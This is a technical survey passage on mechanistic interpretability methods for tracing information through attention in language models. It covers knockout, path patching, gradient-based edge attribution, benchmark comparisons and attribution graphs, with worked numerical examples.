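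In another experiment, Shu removed the values that attention brought to the last position of the prompt from a single source position, that of a candidate answer, and kept the other attention weights unchanged. Averaged over all prompts, this changed the preference for the right colour by −0.002 in GPT-2, +0.086 in Qwen2.5 and −0.045 in Llama3.2. These averages combine opposite effects. In all three models, removal increased the preference when the queried fact came first and decreased it when that fact came second, though the decrease was uncertain in Qwen2.5. The gap between the two cases was 0.30, 0.21 and 0.40 respectively.

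Shu also compared routing with values on both tasks, using a much less direct method than patching. It starts with two prompts that differ in one factor, such as a colour. An inverse map then uses an activation halfway through the model to estimate which change in the input could have produced the difference. This map depends on the model's local derivatives (how each part responds to very small changes), which differ between the two prompts.

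Shu updated the derivatives for one part of the model at a time, such as the attention weights or the values. Each update produced a different estimate of the input change. Shu added a scaled-down version of each estimate to the real model's input and compared the model's response with its response to the true change. The error between the two responses is 1 for an estimate that produces no response, and lower is better.

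| | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5 | Llama3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, routing error | 0.940 | 0.990 | 1.011 |
| Binding, value error | 1.011 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Binding, value minus routing | +0.071 | +0.010 | −0.017 |
| 95% interval | 0.053 to 0.089 | 0.008 to 0.012 | −0.027 to −0.008 |
| Syntax, value minus routing | −0.052 | +0.009 | +0.000 |
| 95% interval | −0.246 to 0.068 | −0.001 to 0.020 | −0.007 to 0.007 |

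A positive difference favours routing. On the binding task, updating the routing part worked better in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, while updating the value part worked better in Llama3.2. On the syntax task, neither was clearly better in any model, since all three intervals include zero. Updating normalization and MLPs reduced the error on the syntax task by 0.223 in GPT-2 and 0.060 in Qwen2.5, while updating attention as a whole reduced it by only 0.015 and 0.008.

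These figures compare how useful two sets of derivatives are for reconstructing an input change, not how much of a model's behaviour depends on routing or values. Most of the reconstructions were poor. The best of the six binding results, for routing in GPT-2, had an error only 6% below that of predicting no response. In Llama3.2, updating the routing part was worse than predicting no response.

The reversal in Llama3.2 also depends on the sentence layout. The difference was −0.032 with the two colours at positions 2 and 8, but only −0.001, with an interval that includes zero, when they were at positions 7 and 11. Each layout had only 16 groups of prompts, and the layouts differed in spacing and context as well as position. To test whether Llama3.2 relies more on values, a researcher would have to patch its values and attention patterns separately, as in step 7, and vary the position of the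 colours while keeping the spacing fixed.

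## Blocking attention between chosen positions

In attention knockout, the researcher stops one position from attending to another, runs the original prompt again and measures how much the output changes. This is simpler than path patching, which requires a counterfactual prompt and a list of the paths to test.

Knockout extends the causal mask to chosen pairs of positions. To block a target position t from a source position s, the researcher sets score(t, s) to minus infinity in every head, usually over a window of several consecutive layers. The softmax then gives s a weight of zero and scales up the remaining weights so that they still sum to one. In the first blocked layer, where nothing else has changed yet, a head's output at t changes by

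Δz(t) = A(t, s) / (1 − A(t, s)) · [ z(t) − u(s) ]

where u(s) is again the content at s and z(t) the head's original output. Take the earlier example of a head with weights 0.75 and 0.25 and contents 4 and 0, so that its output is 3. Blocking the first source lowers the output to 0. Blocking the second raises it to 4, although that source had no content to deliver, because all the attention now goes to the first.

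A knockout can therefore change the output even when the source contributed nothing. The distortion is greatest when a head puts most of its weight on a position with little content, as many heads do with the first token. If that token has a weight of 0.9, blocking it multiplies all the other weights by ten. Setting the source's value vector to zero avoids this because it leaves the attention weights unchanged.

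Knockout also removes everything that t gets from s in those layers, whereas patching changes only what differs between two prompts. If blocking "Mary" lowers the score of the right answer, the answer may have depended on the name itself, its place in the sentence, or just the fact that it is a name. Knockout measures how much the output depends on one connection when everything downstream can change in response to its removal. This is neither a pure nor a total indirect effect, because no second prompt supplies the blocked head's new output.

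A small change doesn't show that s is irrelevant. Information from s may have reached t before the blocked layers or may pass through a position in between, and other heads can compensate for the loss. To limit how much information passes through other positions, *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies how irrelevant images cause errors, blocks attention to those images from every position after the final image, not only from the position that produces the answer.

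Target positions need to be chosen carefully because a model predicts each token at the position before it. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) blocks a model's response from attending to an empty "thinking" block that precedes it. The model predicts the first response token at the last token of that block, where the knockout has no effect, so the measurements start with the second response token. Knockout may also require rewriting the model's attention code, which can introduce errors. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compared its rewritten code with the original on 48 items before blocking anything. The outputs differed by at most 0.00006, and the top answer was always the same.

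### Factual recall

The best-known use of knockout is in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The paper tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on 1,209 prompts and GPT-J, which has 28, on 1,199, using only facts that each model got right. Both models are now far behind current ones, but the experiment remains the template for later work.

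Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"). They did this in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the whole model. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers.

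Some of these drops came from blocking the first position, which lowered the probability regardless of which token was there. When Geva and colleagues left that position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. For the relation tokens in GPT-J, blocking layers 5 to 20 lowered the probability by less than 5% instead of about 20%. They attribute the first position's effect to a positional bias in GPT-like models. Renormalization may also contribute if heads place much of their attention on that position. Both peaks remained with the first position open, so the order of the two transfers doesn't depend on it.

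The size of the drop also depends on how many layers are blocked. Blocking attention to the relation tokens in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no significant effect, and wider windows of layers produced larger drops. The 60% drop therefore doesn't measure how much of the prediction passes from the subject to the last position. Geva and colleagues chose wide windows because information blocked in one layer may already have reached the last position in an earlier one.

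In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to every subject token except the last usually left the prediction intact, while blocking attention to the last one typically cut the prediction's probability by 50% to 100%. To find out what information attention could carry from that token, they converted its residual stream into vocabulary scores and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that token lowered the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

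Finally, they converted each attention sublayer's output at the last position into vocabulary scores in the same way. An "extraction" occurred if the top token matched the model's final answer. They repeated the test while blocking the last position from various others, and counted the prompts with an extraction in at least one layer of GPT-2 XL:

| Positions blocked | Prompts with an extraction |
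|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Subject | 30.2% |
| All non-subject positions, including the last | 31.5% |
| All except the last subject token and the last position | 44.4% |
| All except the first position | 0% |

MLP outputs matched the answer in only 31.3% of prompts. In the subject's residual stream, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the layer of extraction, so the heads were not just copying the most prominent token.

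Geva and colleagues conclude that recall has three steps. First, early MLPs enrich the last subject token with many facts about the subject. Information about the relation then moves to the last position. Finally, attention heads at that position use this information to extract the matching fact from the subject. The knockouts support the order of the two transfers. The evidence for what the transfers contain is weaker because it relies on reading intermediate vectors as vocabulary scores, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation.

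The account may not hold for every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that factual associations in Qwen-based models are concentrated more in attention.

### Severing MLPs or attention

A year before that study, Meng, Bau and colleagues reached a similar account of the subject token in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by restoring information instead of blocking it. They added noise to the subject's embeddings in 1,000 factual prompts, which lowered GPT-2 XL's average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the clean residual stream at one layer and position at a time. This is a denoising experiment, so it measures the pure indirect effect with the noised prompt as baseline.

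Restoration worked best at two sites. The late site is the last position in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The early site is the last subject token in the middle layers, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring ten layers of MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last position, attention outputs mattered more.

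A restored stream at the subject token can affect the answer through heads at later positions that read it as it is, or through MLPs at the subject token that transform it first. To separate these routes, Meng and colleagues restored the clean stream while freezing the later MLP outputs at that token at their noised values. If the MLPs are treated as the mediator, the remaining effect is the pure direct effect of the restored stream.

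When Meng and colleagues froze MLP outputs, the effect disappeared for the lowest layers but changed little for higher layers. The information at the subject token therefore had to pass through middle-layer MLPs before it was useful to later positions. They saw no such change with depth when they froze attention outputs instead.

Only the attention outputs at the subject token were frozen. Heads at the last position could still read from that token, so the attention result doesn't mean that the fact reaches the answer without attention.

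Some prompts also differed from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name, and other prompts had no decisive subject token. In GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers mattered more at the last subject token than in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda found much larger peak effects with noise than with token replacement, so the effect sizes here may not hold for other counterfactuals.

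### Reading an abandoned analysis

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is a garden path sentence. The reader first takes "the deer" as the object of "hunted" and has to drop that reading at "ran". A decoder computes its activations at "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and can't revise them afterwards. Later positions can attend to these outdated activations, to the ones at "ran into the woods", or to both. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) tested which of these the decoder uses.

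Ding followed each garden-path sentence with an unrelated fragment such as "While the nurse washed", and measured how strongly the model preferred to continue with "the baby" as an object rather than as the start of a new clause. To remove the effects of the missing comma and of the verb, Ding used four versions of the first sentence: with "hunted" or "slept", and with or without a comma. The residue of the abandoned analysis is

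residue = (hunted, no comma − slept, no comma) − (hunted, comma − slept, comma)

The residue was positive in all 22 models in this experiment. It averaged 0.72 in log-odds, which roughly doubles the odds of an object. This is 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the noun really is the object.

In nine models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters, Ding replaced the activations at "the deer" with those from the comma version, where the noun is already a subject. The later fragment attended to the new keys and values at "the deer" and the original ones everywhere else. Because the main clause kept its original activations, it could not pass on the change, so the test isolates the information that the later fragment gets directly from the noun phrase.

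This left 37% of the residue when Ding pooled the models, whereas replacing the main clause left 101%. The share left after replacing the noun phrase ranged from 71% in Qwen3-8B to 1% in Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, though the intervals for the last two run from about −35% to just over 20%. So in most of the models, the abandoned analysis affects later text mainly through activations that the model computed before it reached "ran". Replacing these activations only in the upper half of the network had no effect in Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, so the relevant keys and values are in the lower half. In Qwen2.5-7B, they extend somewhat higher.

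Replacing the main clause nearly doubled the residue in the two largest models. Ding attributes this to the main clause pushing later text towards the corrected analysis, so that without it, nothing counteracts the abandoned one. The patch replaces keys and values together, so it doesn't show whether the noun phrase acts through its content or by attracting attention.

Ding fixed the predictions for the main experiments in advance, and the prediction for the noun phrase held in seven of the nine models. But Ding arrived at the formula for the residue after looking at the first two models, and a separate attempt to strengthen the abandoned analysis by changing the context failed its own check. The patching covers only English sentences of this type.

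Ding also used knockout to study explicit corrections, as in "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." followed by "To confirm, the meeting is on". In eight of nine models, the corrected statement still pulled the answer towards "Thursday", compared with a control in which a different event was on Thursday. Blocking attention to that statement in every layer left these shares of the pull:

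| Model | Answer blocked | Later positions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.64 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.08 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.48 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −3.02 | 2.90 |

Ding describes the right-hand column as blocking all later positions. The answer position could probably still attend to the statement, because if it were blocked too, nothing after the statement could depend on the statement, and the pull would be about zero in every model.

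On that reading, the answer in the first five models gets the old value from intermediate positions, such as those in the correction, rather than from the original statement. Qwen2.5-7B shows the reverse. Ding classes Llama-3.1-70B as reading the statement directly, but blocking the later positions also removed the pull, so both routes seem to matter. The figures for Qwen2.5-32B are hard to interpret because the pull in that model was small to begin with. Ding had predicted a different mechanism for these statements and adopted this explanation only after the prediction failed.

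### Gathering a latent variable

Knockout needs a known source position, but some information, such as the language of a passage, is spread over many tokens. Earlier work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that language models hold some quantities in a form they can report. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) examines whether attention brings a variable spread over many tokens to the position where the model must answer a question, or whether a gate admits information that is already there.

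The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, which has standard attention in only every fourth of its 64 layers. Each prompt contained a table matching languages to symbols, followed by a passage in one of those languages. The model had to give the symbol for the passage's language. In a control condition with the same table and passage, it had to say whether the passage contained a question mark.

Mazaheri replaced activations at the question's position with those from a prompt in another language, and measured how the rank of the new language's name changed three to five layers later. The ranks came from the Jacobian lens, a linear map that converts the residual stream into vocabulary scores. They were compared on a logarithmic scale, where a shift of 1 means about a tenth as many tokens ranked above the name.

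At layer 39, replacing the whole residual stream shifted the rank by 1.91, and replacing only the attention output shifted it by 1.62, or 85% as much. Replacing only the MLP output shifted it by −0.40, in the wrong direction. The residual stream's effect at layer 39 was at least 17 times its effect at any layer tested below 36. In the control condition, replacing the attention output shifted the rank by only 0.10, so attention's contribution depends on the question.

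Head 15, one of the layer's 24, had as large an effect as the whole attention output. But the evidence for this single head is limited. Heads 13 and 14 each had about half its effect, and head 16 had twice its effect in the opposite direction. In a second task, where the model had to track objects as they were swapped, head 15 had only about a fifth of the stream's effect.

The results for attention heads in the language task also come from one random pairing of prompts. Mazaheri tried four pairings in the object task. Between 15 and 23 of the 42 components were significant in each pairing, but only 14 were significant in all four. Of the twelve components that were significant in some pairings but not others, ten were heads in layer 39.

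The lens also overstated the effect on behaviour. In 80 pairs of prompts, patching the stream, the attention output or head 15 shifted the rank by similar amounts, between 1.63 and 1.83. But patching the stream changed the model's answer to the predicted symbol in 29 pairs, while patching the attention output did so in one and patching head 15 in none. The attention patches moved the answer scores in the predicted direction, but much less than the stream patch did.

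Mazaheri calls the gathering of information necessary but not sufficient. The ablations support necessity mainly for the residual stream. Replacing the stream at layer 39 with an average lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points when the model had to name the language and by 12 when it had to give the symbol. The same ablation of the attention output lowered accuracy by 2 points in each case, not clearly different from zero. Mazaheri also did not run path patching, so the 85% compares two separate patches and does not measure the share of the stream's effect that came through attention.

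The source of the edge is still unknown. Patching the last twelve tokens of the passage had almost no effect at the question's position, perhaps because the rest of the passage still carried information about its language. A new language patched in at layer 33 had disappeared by layers 46 to 51, but about half the effect of a patch at layer 36 survived. Mazaheri suspects that later heads attended to the passage again and restored the original language. Blocking attention to the passage after an early patch would test this, but Mazaheri did not try it.

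## Scoring every cross-position edge with gradients

Researchers use path patching and knockout to test routes they already suspect. Searching for unknown routes this way would take a separate model run for every edge. A head has one value edge and one key edge for each pair of positions it can read across, including a position paired with itself, so it has n(n + 1) edges on a prompt of n tokens. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 39,168 such edges on a 16-token prompt and about 144 million on a 1,000-token prompt. Each new pair of prompts would require all those runs again.

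Edges within a position add many more to the total. On the Mary-and-John task, Haklay and colleagues count an average of about 593,000 edges per prompt in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. Gradient methods estimate the effects of all edges at once, so they don't need a separate run for each edge.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, derive the estimate for edges. Let M be the metric, such as the logit difference, and let z(u) and z*(u) be the outputs of a source component u on the clean and counterfactual prompts. The residual stream is a sum, so z(u) is one of the terms in the input of a later component v at the same position. Patching the edge from u to v replaces that term in v's input and nowhere else, which shifts the input by z*(u) − z(u). If the shift is small, the metric changes by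 approximately

g(u → v) = [ z*(u) − z(u) ] · ∇ᵥM

where ∇ᵥM is the gradient at v's input. It gives the rate at which the metric changes as each entry of that input changes. Suppose the stream has only two entries, the source's output changes by (2, −1), and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3). The edge's score is then 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. For another source whose output changes by (0, 1), the same gradient gives a score of 0.3.

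Running the model once on each prompt gives the change in every component's output, and one backward pass through the clean run gives the gradient at every input. After these three passes, scoring each edge takes only a dot product.

The method needs a metric whose gradient isn't zero on the clean prompt. The KL divergence from the original model's output, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ, doesn't work because it can't be negative and is zero when nothing has changed. The unpatched model is therefore at the minimum, where the gradient and every edge's score are zero. The logit difference avoids this problem.

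The formula holds only when u and v are at the same position, because u's output is a term in v's input only in that case. If u is at position 3 and v is at position 7, a change in u reaches v only through attention, which transforms it. Multiplying the raw change at position 3 by the gradient at position 7 would ignore that transformation.

### Edges through a head

To extend the method, Haklay and colleagues add "crossing edges", which connect the same head at two positions. Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), recomputes the head's output at position t after replacing one value, key or query vector, and uses the gradient only from there on:

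score = [ z*(t) − z(t) ] · ∇M, with the gradient taken at the head's output z(t)

The new output z*(t) depends on which vector comes from the counterfactual prompt:

- For a value edge, v*(s) replaces v(s) and the attention weights stay the same, so z*(t) = z(t) + A(t, s) W_O [ v*(s) − v(s) ].
- For a key edge, the score for position s becomes q(t)·k*(s) / √d. The softmax then recomputes all the weights, and the values stay the same.
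- For a query edge, the score for position s becomes q*(t)·k(s) / √d, again with new weights and old values.

In the earlier numerical example, new contents alone changed a head's output by +3, and new weights alone changed it by −1. If the new weights came from a changed key and the gradient at the head's output is 0.5, the value edge scores +1.5 and the key edge −0.5. Neither score includes the joint effect of changing the contents and the weights.

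Individual query edges can have nonzero effects even when replacing the whole query has none. A head has only one query at each position, but the query formula replaces it in one attention score at a time, so each query edge belongs to a pair of positions. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions with contents 4 and 0, so its output is 2, and the new query raises both attention scores by 1.1. Replacing the query in both scores leaves the attention pattern and the output unchanged. Replacing it in only the first score changes the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and the output to 3, while replacing it in only the second changes the output to 1, so the two query edges have effects of +1 and −1.

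In this graph, a route from an MLP at position 3 to an MLP at position 7 has three edges. The first runs from the first MLP to a head's key or value at position 3, the second is the crossing edge to that head's output at position 7, and the third runs from there to the second MLP. The first and third edges are scored with the original formula. Each edge is scored separately, so a high score on the crossing edge does not identify which component wrote the information at position 3.

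### Aligning prompts of different lengths

Researchers can easily average position-specific scores over prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where only the noun and the years vary. If other prompts use "Black Plague" instead of "war", every later token shifts to a later position.

Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, an ordered list of spans that together cover every token in a prompt. "War" and "Black Plague" would both fall into a span called "subject". The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores of all the token-level edges between them, averaged over the prompts. To test a circuit, they translate each of its edges back into the corresponding token-level edges. Positive and negative scores can still cancel within a span, so some of the problems of pooling remain when spans are long.

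Some schemas were written by hand, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others. Claude proposed three schemas from three sets of five prompts and merged them into one, which had to fit at least 80% of those prompts. In one version, Claude also received a mask marking the tokens with a large influence on the metric, estimated from the gradient at each token's embedding. On the year prompts, the schema made with the mask separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human schema did. Without the mask, all four digits shared a span, and small circuits were less faithful.

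Haklay and colleagues report that, in the best of three attempts for each setting, 92% to 100% of prompts were validly divided into spans. Single attempts were less reliable, with one as low as 48%. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so the Mary-and-John prompts had to be split into two datasets according to which name comes first.

### Circuit size and faithfulness

To build a circuit, Haklay and colleagues start at the logits of the last position and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score that leads into the circuit so far. They then remove any node with no path back to an input embedding. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it:

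| Task | Model | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B | logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | probability of valid years minus invalid years |
| Winobias | Llama-3-8B | logit of correct profession minus incorrect one |

The main measure of faithfulness was how often the circuit and the full model had the same top token. In all four combinations of task and model, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore positions. On the year task, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges.

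Some of this reduction follows from how the circuits are defined, because an edge in a circuit without positions counts as up to twelve copies on a 12-token year prompt. The reduction still matters to anyone reading the circuit, because the extra copies do not help explain the behaviour.

The Winobias results show why testing a single circuit size is not enough. Haklay and colleagues kept only the prompts where Llama-3-8B followed a gender stereotype and gave the wrong profession. Small circuits often gave the correct answer instead, and the stereotyped answer returned as the circuits grew. The effect was stronger in the position-aware circuits. A researcher who looked only at a small circuit could have concluded that the model was not biased on these prompts.

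### Saturated attention

The linear estimate can be far from the result of exact patching. When Syed and colleagues compared the two on a task of completing Python documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. For the outliers they examined, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its counterfactual value, so the initial slope overestimated the total change.

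The softmax can produce the opposite error, making an edge with a large effect look unimportant. Suppose a head gives one position 99% of its attention and the counterfactual key lowers that position's score by 6. The weight falls to about 20%, a change of −0.79. But near 99% the softmax is almost flat, with a slope of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the linear estimate is only −0.06.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found many such false negatives among the keys and queries of Pythia-12B. They score each node's total effect on the metric, not the effects of single edges. Their corrected method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights with the new key or query, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient at the weights. For all keys and queries together, the correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

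For keys, AtP* does the same calculation as PEAP. With the values fixed, a head's output is a linear function of its attention weights, so the linear approximation gives the same result whether it starts at the weights or at the output. AtP* then sums a key's effects over every position that attends to it, whereas PEAP keeps a separate score for each of those positions. The methods differ more for queries, because AtP* replaces the whole query at once. In the example with two query edges of +1 and −1, AtP* would correctly give zero.

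### Cancelling routes

A node's effect can also disappear from the estimate when the node acts through two routes in opposite directions. Suppose a node has a direct effect of +10 on the metric and an indirect effect of −9.5 through later layers, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimate is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, one-twentieth of the true total.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk with GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through one layer's contribution to zero. This is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its clean value. The final score is the sum of the absolute values of the L estimates, divided by L − 1 because dropping the node's own layer always gives zero.

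If the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through layer 5, dropping layer 5 gives 10. Dropping the node's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other ten gives 0.025. The score is (10 + 10 × 0.025) / 11, or about 0.93. This is almost twice the true effect of 0.5, but the node now ranks high enough for someone to check it.

The evidence that cancellation caused the errors is mixed. Kramár and colleagues highlight three false negatives that GradDrop corrected. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects largely cancelled. The third node had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain its error, though two indirect routes may have cancelled each other.

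GradDrop removes a layer's attention and MLP together, so it doesn't separate direct from attention-mediated effects. One could get a linear estimate of the direct effect between a source and a target at the same position by setting the gradient to zero at only the attention outputs in every layer between them. This would take less compute than the exact measurement, so it could be run first.

### Integrated gradients

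Another correction is to average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. For an activation with clean value a and counterfactual value a*, the estimate is

(a* − a) · (1/Z) Σᵢ ∇M( aᵢ )

where the points a₁ to a_Z lie on the line between a* and a. With infinitely many points, this would equal the exact effect of replacing that activation. In the saturated head, five evenly spaced points that end at the clean score give an estimate of −0.69 for the change in the attention weight. The single gradient gave −0.06, and the true change was −0.79.

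There are two common versions. In 2024, Michael Hanna and colleagues proposed interpolating the model's inputs, so that all activations change together and Z runs are enough to score every edge. Marks and colleagues interpolate the activations themselves, one layer at a time, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers. Interpolating the inputs avoids this extra compute, but the average no longer converges to the exact effect of one edge, because everything else in the model changes too.

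### Benchmark results

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on a common set of models and tasks. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. A circuit's faithfulness is 1 if it reproduces the full model's logit difference and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component ablated. The table gives the average distance from 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better:

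| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| With interpolated inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| With interpolated activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
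| Attribution to whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Interpolated inputs gave the best results on average across the benchmark, but on the hard science questions, the original single-gradient method did better than either refinement. Scores for whole nodes did much worse than scores for edges, probably because including a node means including all its outgoing edges.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues also tested a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. They measured how often a method ranked a true edge above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Interpolated activations scored 0.81, and exact patching scored 0.28. They note that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was so slow. It also tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are missing at once. Neither reason obviously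 explains a score below 0.5.

The benchmark provides little evidence about cross-position edges, because its nodes are heads and MLPs without positions, and the original comparison didn't include PEAP or AtP*. The average also gives most of its weight to large circuits. Circuits with under 10% of the edges, the ones a person could hope to read, make up only a tenth of the range.

Later work has improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well in a competition based on the benchmark. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the attribution method RelP outperforms the others on the benchmark. RelP needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

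RelP achieves this by freezing the attention weights and parts of the normalization and MLPs, which makes the rest of the computation linear. In the form that Arora and colleagues describe, no gradient passes through queries or keys, so RelP scores only the value path and misses every routing edge, even though it leads the benchmark. In the Mary-and-John circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries, so RelP would give that link a score of zero.

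### Testing the shortlist

A high score means that a small step towards the counterfactual, along that edge alone, would change the metric on the clean prompt. For a crossing edge in PEAP, the step is in the head's output. An exact run is needed to determine whether replacing the whole activation would also have a large effect. Syed and colleagues recommend using gradients to discard most of the graph, then searching the rest more slowly with exact patching. On the documentation task, this combination recovered the known circuit better than gradients alone.

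Testing even a long shortlist, such as the 200 highest-scoring of the 39,168 value and key edges in a 16-token prompt, takes only 200 runs per pair of prompts, about 0.5% of the number needed to test every edge. The researcher also has to test the surviving edges together, since the scores measure each edge separately and backup heads can make an important edge look unimportant.

Exact runs on a shortlist catch false positives but can't find edges that the gradients missed. For nodes, Kramár and colleagues address this by patching random subsets of those left off the shortlist. The results give a statistical bound on how large an effect could still be hidden among them.

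## Tracing feature-to-feature edges through attention heads

The gradient methods in the previous section score edges between whole heads and MLPs, each of which may do several unrelated things. Attribution graphs use features as nodes instead. Ameisen and colleagues build a separate graph for each prompt, with a node for every active transcoder feature, token embedding and reconstruction error, and for the output logits. An edge is the linear effect of one node on another.

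A transformer isn't linear, so they first build a version of the model that is almost linear on the chosen prompt. This "local replacement model" differs from the original in three ways:

- Transcoder features take the place of the MLPs.
- A constant error term at each layer and position makes up the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's.
- The attention patterns and the denominators used in normalization keep the values they had when the original model ran the prompt.

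On that prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model. It may still use different mechanisms, in which case changing activations would affect the two models differently. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same construction with ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer. In code, freezing an attention pattern means detaching it from the gradient computation, while the head's OV matrix stays attached.

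With the patterns frozen, each head is linear, and normalization with a frozen denominator only multiplies by a constant. The one nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation threshold. A feature's input, before the threshold, is therefore the sum of its incoming edges. The edge from feature f at position s to feature g at position t is

edge(f → g) = a_f · w(f → g)

where a_f is the activation of the source and w is the change in the target's input per unit of that activation. If one head carries the whole signal, and we leave out the constant from normalization,

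w(f → g) = A(t, s) · e_gᵀ W_OV d_f

Here d_f is the direction the source writes to, and e_g is the direction the target reads from. Suppose the source has an activation of 2, the head gives its position a weight of 0.5, and the last factor is 3. The edge is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. Removing the source would lower the target's input by 3 if all other features, attention patterns and denominators stayed fixed. In mediation terms, the edge is a pure direct effect, and the mediator is everything held fixed.

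### What a cross-position edge leaves out

If several layers lie between the features, w adds up all the paths between them and doesn't show which heads carried the signal. Suppose the source is at position 3, again with an activation of 2, and the target is at position 7. Head B is in a later layer than head A, and the signal has three paths:

| Path | Effect per unit of the source |
|---|---|
| Head A, from position 3 to 7 | +1.5 |
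| Head B, from position 3 to 7 | −0.5 |
| Head A from position 3 to 5, then head B from 5 to 7 | +1.0 |

The sum is 2, so the graph has an edge of 4. The graph doesn't show that one path works against the others or that part of the signal stops at position 5.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the edge also leaves out what determines where each head attends. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a made-up acronym. After "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph shows strong paths to the output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each of which supplies a letter, but almost no influence from "National". They suspect that "National" matters mainly through its effect on the attention patterns.

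Pruning can make a word that acts only through routing even harder to notice. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. Such a word has no strong edges, so pruning is likely to remove its node.

The usual quality scores for these graphs don't reflect the omission, because they compare the influence that runs through features with the influence that runs through uninterpretable error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports gains of 0.04 on one such score and 0.008 on another, averaged over 100 prompts, from a cross-layer transcoder that divides its active features flexibly between layers. But the attention patterns are frozen in every graph, so a graph could get a perfect score without showing why any head attended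 where it did. Kamath and colleagues say that for many prompts this missing information makes the graphs useless.

### Checkpoints and head loadings

Kamath and colleagues recover the identity of the heads by preventing any edge from crossing more than one attention layer. They do this by placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, a method they call checkpointing. In the example above, the path through both heads becomes an edge from position 3 to a feature at position 5 and, at a later layer, an edge from position 5 to position 7. An edge can still combine several heads from the same layer, but it no longer contains chains of heads from different layers.

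The features come from SAEs on the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues divide each edge into a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that stays on the residual stream. For features at different positions, the residual part is zero. The attention part is

Σₕ a_f · a_g · ( v_gᵀ W_OV,h v_f ) · A_h(t, s)

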